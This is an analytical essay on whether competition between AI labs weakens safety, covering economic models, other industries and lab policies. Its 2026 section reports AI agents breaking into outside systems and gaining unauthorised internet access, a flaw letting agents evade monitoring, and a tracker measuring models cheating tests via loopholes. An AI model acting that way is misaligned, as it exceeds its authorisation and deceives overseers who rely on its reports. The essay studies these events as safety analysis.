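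Lawsuits can make a company care about people who never bought its product. A company that pays damages has higher costs than a careful competitor, so competition strengthens the incentive to be careful. But courts cannot collect more than a company owns. Suppose a lab worth $500bn has a 1% chance each year of causing $10tn of damage. Society's expected loss is $100bn a year, but the lab's own is at most $5bn. The lab would refuse to pay $10bn a year for a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard would be worth ten times its price to society.

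Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that governments should make frontier labs insure against catastrophes, because insurers do not have to choose between safety work and faster models. It also predicts that few insurers would offer this cover, so labs would struggle to shop around for a lenient one. Insurers can also run out of money, so the largest disasters would still cost more than anyone could pay.

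Rivals also have a reason to look for faults that a product's maker would rather not find. Since 2014 Google's Project Zero team has searched for security flaws in software from Microsoft, Apple and others. It normally publishes them after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed them. AI labs can test each other's public models in much the same way, but not models that a rival uses only internally.

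Several labs can also try different safety methods. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit a written list of principles. Other labs could then adopt it. A single lab might never have tried it, or might have had no competitor's results to compare with its own. This advantage shrinks if the labs copy one another so closely that their models share the same faults.

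Finally, rivalry limits the power of any one company. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks. A company with the only advanced AI could decide who used it and on what terms. Competitors make that harder, but they don't make an accident at any one lab less likely, and each new lab is another place where one could happen.

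### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to use these pressures in a strategy it calls a "race to the top". A lab would show that it can build leading models while taking safety seriously. Customers and recruits would come to expect the same from other labs, which would then have to match it.

AI companies have imitated some of each other's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy setting out the safeguards it would adopt as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within eight months. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But governments were also asking for these policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write them. Publishing a policy is also much easier than keeping to it when a rival is about to release a better model.

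The strategy works only for a lab near the front, since competitors have little reason to copy a company that takes none of their customers. This leads some people who fear AI to help build it, reasoning that others will develop the technology anyway and that a careful lab at the frontier could set standards, study the most capable models and perhaps reach dangerous capabilities first. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google.

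The objection to starting a more careful lab is that it adds a competitor. Suppose four labs are equally likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and whichever gets there first has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Then a careful fifth lab joins. All five are now equally likely to be first, but the new lab would have only a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the other four don't change, the overall risk falls from 40% to 36%. If the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 45%, the overall risk returns to 40%.

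The newcomer must also stay careful while competing with labs that take more risk. Its founders believe that others will build the technology anyway, but each person who acts on that belief makes it more likely that others will.

The objection is weaker if the careful lab replaces a careless one, or if the industry is already so competitive that one more entrant hardly matters. An entrant that does not need to win customers, such as the cautious public developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider, would also find it easier to go slowly than a private lab would. Private labs have to raise billions of dollars from investors who expect them to keep up with rivals.

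### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies AI to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This advice hurts the agency's reputation, so both the agency and the lab may pay for extra safety training. The model covers ordinary accidents like this, not catastrophes.

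If the agencies do the last of the safety training themselves, each one ends up with a model trained on this much safety data:

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b measures how much accidents cost before any extra training, β is how quickly those costs fall as data increases, λ is the price of each additional example, and A is how much profit an agency gains when its costs fall. Competition affects A. An agency with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals, so it values safety more than the industry does as a whole. It values it (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much, where m is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their services become more alike. When γ is 0.8, the ratio is 1.7 for two agencies and 3.7 for five.

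The table applies Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.8 and β = 1, so that doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. It sets the amount of data that each of two competing agencies uses at 100.

| Number of agencies | Safety data each uses when competing | Amount that would maximise the industry's profit | Amount that would be best for the industry and its customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
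| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Competing agencies always use more safety data than they would if they maximised their joint profit. But each agency uses less as the number of agencies grows, because it has fewer customers and so gains less from avoiding accidents. Two agencies use less than would be best for the market, while five use slightly more. The result for five agencies is weak, because these figures ignore any harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for. In an extension of the model, counting this harm raises the ideal amount of safety data if training can prevent most of the harm.

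The lab's incentives are worse. In the main version of the model, accidents do not hurt its reputation, and it profits from safety only by charging agencies a higher fee. Suppose the lab keeps half the gain from each deal, charges a flat subscription and has data that suit the agencies' work less well than their own (in Tsoy's model, only the square root of its data counts). It then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the shortfall themselves, so their chatbots need not be less safe, but safety costs more. An agency could not compensate for neglected work that only a lab can do, such as checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests.

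Tsoy finds in an appendix that adding a second lab lowers the fee, because the agencies have a better alternative, but does not change spending on safety. In this model, therefore, competition among the businesses that use AI improves safety much more than competition among the labs that make it. Making the lab liable for some of the agencies' existing accident costs has no effect either, because the lab adds those costs to its price.

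### When a lab can win by launching first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that, unlike Tsoy's businesses, gain from acting early. Each has a new AI system that may be unsafe, and can launch it now or test it for one period before deciding. If a firm launches an unsafe system, the system causes a catastrophe, and the firm then withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If only one firm launches early and its system is safe, that firm keeps most of the market when the other enters.

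Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Supplying the whole market earns $1bn a period with a safe system and costs $1bn in damages with an unsafe one. Testing finds every fault, the correlation between the two systems' faults is 0.5, and a firm that launches first keeps 90% of the market. The model gives each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
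|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | $287m | $156m |
| **Firm launches now** | $317m | $237m |

Launching now pays each firm more, whatever its rival does, so both launch. Each then expects $50m less than if both had tested. There is also a two-in-three chance that at least one system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe that a test would have prevented.

If the early firm would keep only 70% of the market, each firm would prefer to test if its rival also tested, but would launch if it expected its rival to launch. Both could end up launching because each feared the other would. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out".

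Similar technology makes the race more likely. If the firms' faults are unrelated, both firms are certain to launch only when an early launcher would keep over 99% of the market. That threshold falls to 72% if their systems are always safe or unsafe together, because a firm with a safe system then knows its rival's is safe too and gains more from signing up customers early. Labs that use much the same methods therefore have more reason to hurry, and having several of them brings less benefit.

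Competition can also make firms delay a launch even though they would earn more in total by launching. When tests are unreliable and the systems share faults, each firm may hold back to see what happens to the other's customers, and both can end up waiting. The public is still better off when both firms wait if a catastrophe would do enough damage and the two periods matter about equally.

Choi and colleagues also calculate what share of the damage a firm with no rival should pay for. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit and would be too cautious if it paid for all the harm. It would then launch at the best time for society. Two firms might still launch too early, because each would want to launch first.

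The model leaves out how much firms spend on making their systems safe. It also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system. If an AI system had copied itself elsewhere, or people had already downloaded its weights, the owner could not withdraw it, and a premature launch would be worse than in the model.

How well the model fits frontier AI depends on how much a lab gains by being first. Leads on capability rankings are short, which suggests the gain is small, but few business customers leave their supplier, so it could be larger.

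### Evidence from other industries

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked before anyone had finished it. More promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.

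Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn. Anyone can look up the quality scores, so secrecy does not explain the rushed work. Scientists seem to have gained more from being first than from producing a better structure.

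In the market for vehicle emissions tests, customers wanted lenient tests. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28m tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Drivers want a certificate, and other people breathe most of the pollution. Price restrictions also left garages with fewer honest ways to compete. Garages do not choose their locations at random, so the comparison is not as good as an experiment, but the loss of customers is what one would expect if drivers were shopping for leniency. AI labs could also shop for lenient testers if they were free to choose who tested their models.

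Restaurants are a more hopeful case. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. It also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, compared with the rest of California.

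This last result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that hospital admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that grades changed where people ate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced illness. The study also tests the effect of information on an already competitive industry, rather than the effect of more competition.

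Financial pressure can affect airline safety even though accidents are highly visible. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Competition that lowers profits could therefore make flying more dangerous. Yet accident rates kept falling after the American government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Airlines still had to meet government safety standards, and better aircraft and training may have outweighed any harm from lower profits.

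Boeing's 737 MAX is a single but well-documented case. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737 instead. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor.

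Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m a plane if regulators required that training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives later named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the causes.

Boeing's customers were airlines with their own engineers and strong reasons to avoid a crash, but they could not judge a danger that Boeing had not told them about. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20bn. Losses that large are a strong incentive to avoid a repeat, but they came only after passengers had died. Competition was not the whole cause, since Airbus faced the same competition and its A320neo had no comparable disaster.

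### Which AI risks competition reduces

Competition improves safety most reliably when buyers can recognise a danger before they choose a product and would suffer from it themselves. It tends to reduce safety when the danger is hidden or falls on other people. A large reward for being first can also lead competitors to sacrifice quality, even when anyone can check it, as happened in structural biology.

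AI risks differ widely on these points:

| Risk | What a buyer can see | Who suffers most | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | A great deal, through daily use | The buyer | Safer |
| Leaks of a customer's data | Little until there is a leak | The buyer and its own customers | Safer, mostly after publicised leaks |
| Flattery and unhealthy dependence | Little, and some users enjoy it | The user | Mixed |
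| Help with fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons | Mainly the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake | Strangers | Less safe |
| Loss of control over a model inside a lab | Almost nothing | Potentially everyone | Less safe |

Competition can weaken safeguards against misuse, as it can weaken emissions tests. An honest customer gets no direct benefit when a model refuses to help a terrorist, but is annoyed when it refuses to answer a legitimate question about chemistry. A lab can therefore win business by loosening its safeguards. Flattery is a subtler problem, because competition for users' approval can reward it until enough people complain.

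Some risks belong in more than one row. An AI agent that ignores instructions and deletes a customer's files is an unreliable product, and it might also be an early sign that its developer cannot control the model. Customers will demand a fix, and the fix may make the model easier to control. But customers can judge only the behaviour they see, so a lab could satisfy them by training the model to stop deleting files without fixing the underlying cause.

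The most dangerous risks are mostly those that buyers are least able to judge. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100bn of losses. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies. The same experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks in general, but held developers and governments most responsible for preventing them.

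Better information can reveal a hidden danger, but buyers also need a reason to care about it. Euro NCAP addressed this in 2009 by combining its separate scores into one overall rating, so a carmaker that wanted five stars to impress buyers had to protect pedestrians as well. A combined rating could put similar pressure on AI labs if they let independent testers examine their models before release and if enough customers refused to buy a model with a poor score.

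## What have AI labs done to safety under competitive pressure?

Customers can't see how long a lab tested a model before releasing it. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who said this was the time to be more cautious, not less.

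The labs' policies and release dates are public, but accounts of what happened inside a lab come mostly from anonymous staff, former employees, or the lab itself. Even when nobody disputes what a lab did, competition may not be the reason.

### Less time for testing

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Some of them said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with only a few days might have missed them.

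OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is partly reasonable, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and o3 was a smaller step from its predecessor than GPT-4 had been. But the defence does not address another complaint. OpenAI had said it would train special versions of its models to test how much they could help someone build a biological weapon, and the newspaper found that it had done this only with older, weaker models.

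Competition has also made long tests a greater disadvantage for labs. On Epoch AI's index, a new model took the lead about every seven weeks between early 2024 and mid-2026. At that rate, a lab that tested each model for six months would release it after three or four newer models had taken the lead.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, based on staff accounts, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week. The company said it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In a later lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who killed himself alleged that Sam Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google.

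Safety teams also compete for chips with the rest of the company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He criticized OpenAI's priorities and did not mention a rival, although a company under less pressure to sell products might have found it easier to give the team the chips.

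### Late safety reports

Labs usually publish a report on a model's risks and test results, called a system card or model card, when they release it. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing:

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. It had called the first release experimental.
- **OpenAI** released its Deep Research tool on 2 February and the system card on 25 February. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, which came out in April, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.
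- **xAI** released Grok 4 on 9 July and its model card in late August.

None of the three companies blamed competition. Of the three, Google's timing fits that explanation best, because Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. A three-week delay is nearly half the time a typical model leads. But a late report does not prove that the lab tested the model late or badly. Google may have finished its tests before the release and been slow to write them up.

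xAI's delay drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who had an interest in embarrassing a competitor and may also have been right. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both published strict safety rules in 2023 and later made exceptions that depend on what other companies do. Those exceptions are the clearest evidence that competition affects safety policy.

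| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the risk was "high" or below | April 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic | September 2023: Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind | February 2026: Anthropic would delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and considered the risk of catastrophe significant |

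OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful competitor. If several labs adopted the same rule, one reckless newcomer could allow them all to relax their safeguards. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had added a similar warning that its use of its own safety measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

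Anthropic argued that a careful developer stopping while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's other reasons were that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had expected when it wrote the first policy.

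This makes some sense, because a pause by one lab protects the public less if its rivals soon build the same thing. But Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only when it is ahead, which may seldom happen. The leading models often score so closely that no lab can be sure it is ahead, and a lab that paused for more than a few weeks would probably lose the lead that its pause depended on.

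In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which METR has reviewed. Outsiders therefore learn more about the dangers than they did under the old policy, but have less assurance about how the company will respond to them.

Other labs have also changed course. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some made their new conditions depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

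These documents show that the companies consider their rivals when deciding how much safety to promise, but not that any lab has used its new freedom to release a model it would previously have held back.

### Staff who resigned, and staff who were fired

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not name a rival or describe a safety measure the company had abandoned. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in late summer, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard.

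Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI, was more specific about the cause. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* reprints his statement, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

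Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared what growing pressure would lead it to do. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how some staff see the race, but it does little to show that Anthropic had already cut corners.

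Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By his account, at least part of the problem is that nobody knows how to align it.

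OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the end of September, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of a serious security incident that summer, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three denied leaking and warned that the company might use their dismissal to limit outside audits. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) says OpenAI also referred to a further breach of trust without explaining it. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without more evidence.

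The disagreement behind the case is more relevant to competition than the dismissals are. Staff check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but researchers at several labs had discussed designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less. Such a model might be more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni wanted the companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also worried about setting off a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

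A lab that kept its models' reasoning readable could fall behind on capability if a rival stopped doing so. The rival's customers might not notice the change, because labs already hide most of this reasoning from them.

### Did haste cause the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

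Both companies were doing safety work at the time, testing how dangerous their models were, so the race is not clearly to blame. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards so that its tests would reveal the models' full abilities. A more careless lab might have skipped the tests and had no accident to report. Staff at both companies had underestimated what the agents could do, a mistake people can make even when they aren't rushed.

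Ordinary error is a weaker explanation for what happened next. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, but in September another research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. The company may have resumed work too early, or the remaining faults may have been hard to find. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because teams of agents that OpenAI later assigned to look for weaknesses found previously unknown flaws in widely used outside software.

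But METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI might have found some of the faults sooner if it had invited such a review before running its most capable agents.

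Showing that haste caused an incident would require evidence that a manager shortened or skipped a check to meet a deadline. Business Standard's account of the incidents mentions no such decision. The pace of the race may still have contributed, even if nobody at either lab knowingly took a risk, because capabilities were improving within months and the people designing the test environments had little time to catch up.

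### What the pauses cost

OpenAI responded by slowing down. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company had early evidence that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own policy. Following that policy, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, even though its rivals were close and had not promised to wait.

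After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of the models. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says people had expected in October. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

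Other labs also held back. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

| Step | Time lost | What rivals did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
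| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have come out | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index by 11 November |
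| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks for some training environments | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |

Rivals did release models during each gap, but they had been working on them for months and would probably have released them anyway. There is no sign that a competitor sped up because OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI was also back at the front within days of the new record, when GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's index.

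The pauses did little to slow capability progress. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index, a lab that made no progress during both pauses, 25 days in total, would have lost about one point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The financial cost is harder to estimate. OpenAI expected to spend $50bn on compute in 2026, so 11 days' worth is about $1.5bn, but much of its compute was still serving customers or doing other work.

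The labs may have had motives other than safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions three that cynics might suggest: keeping newcomers out, controlling spending before going public, and coping with a chip shortage. Saving money is a weak explanation for pauses this short, because a lab has to pay for most of its chips whether or not it uses them. Embarrassment probably mattered more. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, and carrying on as before would have looked bad to customers and politicians.

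The pauses show that a leading lab can stop alone for a few weeks and remain competitive, but not whether it could do so for six months. OpenAI's managers may have thought the danger large enough to justify the delay, or a short delay may set a lab back less than it does in Li Gan's model.

The restraint was also temporary. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model to reach "high" for speeding up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Its policy requires better safeguards for a dangerous model, so reaching a threshold delays the release but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

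### What independent ratings found

If competition were steadily eroding safety, one might expect the labs' safety ratings to fall. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asks a panel of researchers to grade companies on practices such as testing, safety policies and whistleblower protection. A score of 4.0 is an A, and a score near zero is an F.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
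|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored higher the second time, although Anthropic's gain was negligible. The earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), used fewer indicators, so small changes mean little. Labs can also improve on average while getting worse at something important. The panel credited OpenAI for a wide range of tests and for working with outside testers, but criticised it for weakening its pledge to pause. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

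These grades are opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long wanted strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concern. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not cover the summer's incidents and pauses.

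In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that directly measures how models behave as agents, using 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often they cheated by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model. Google's more expensive Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

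OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for business customers, and their models cheat least. This fits the idea that competition improves safety when a fault would hurt the buyer. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which mostly protect people other than the buyer, weakened when testers kept trying to get around them.

### Competition and its rival explanations

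Competition is one reason safety might fall short, and weak regulation is another. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Regulation seems to make some difference, since the Future of Life Institute reports that labs published fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. But Mistral still came last, even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

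Competition gives labs a reason to cut safeguards, and weak regulation allows them to. The labs also influence the rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who often criticises AI companies, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

Safety testing methods are immature. Models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a lab could double its testing time and still miss a dangerous ability. A monopolist would have the same problem but might have more time to solve it, so competition could worsen the problem even if no lab deliberately cut its safety budget.

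Rapid growth could also be to blame. Any company growing as fast as Anthropic would struggle to train its staff and keep its procedures up to date. But Anthropic has the highest safety grade, so growth can't be the main reason some labs do worse than others.

Competition alone cannot explain why AI labs' safety grades differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI compete in the same market under much the same American laws, yet their grades range from C+ to F. Managers evidently have some choice about how to respond to pressure. Competition could still have lowered standards at all three labs, but comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

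To measure how competition affects a lab's caution, researchers would need a similar lab with no rivals, and none exists. The closest available comparison is with the period before ChatGPT, when Google kept its chatbot from the public over safety concerns and OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4. Both companies moved faster once they had close competitors, as expected if competition reduces caution. But the models, the tests and the number of customers also changed during those years, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

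The evidence that competition was a cause is strongest where companies said so themselves, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did in their policies. It is weaker for testing times, because OpenAI disputes its testers' accounts, and weakest for the incidents of 2026. None of this evidence can show how much safer the models would have been without a race.

If labs published when testers received each model, when they finished, and which checks they skipped, researchers could compare releases that came soon after a rival's launch with those that did not. If testing was consistently shorter after a rival's launch, competition would be a much more convincing explanation than growth or immature methods, which do not change from one month to the next.

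## Can the labs limit the race without stopping innovation?

OpenAI stopped some of its training for a few weeks in 2026 and stayed at the frontier. A lab would find it much harder to slow down for a year unless its rivals did the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them to.

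### When rivals hold back

In the model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research steadily raises a safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle. A firm at full speed improves its AI faster than the threshold rises. There is no danger while the more capable AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

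Suppose a year of full-speed progress in capability raises a firm's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Safety advances at half that speed, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. Both firms start at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by about 5% a year and neither risks a disaster.

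The table applies the model's formulas to this example, with values in multiples of a firm's current annual profit. It assumes that the danger stays the same however far the firms go above the threshold.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Value of each firm if both race | Value of each firm if both pace | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Race |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Race or pace |
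| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pace |

At a 3% annual risk of disaster, either firm would gain by racing even if the other paced, so a promise to pace would not last. The firms count only their own lost profits, but the public might not consider this risk low, because 3% a year adds up to about a one-in-four chance of disaster within ten years.

At 7%, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if one races, its AI goes above the threshold and the other faces the danger whether or not it slows down, so the other may as well race too. Each firm therefore does what it expects its rival to do. In this range, someone could start a race by convincing both firms that a race had begun, without offering either a larger reward.

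At 12% a year, a firm with a lead would rather hold back for a while than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows down. As long as it stays ahead, it alone decides whether anyone crosses the threshold. The two firms therefore would not both race permanently. In this example, the boundaries between the three outcomes are 5% and 10% a year.

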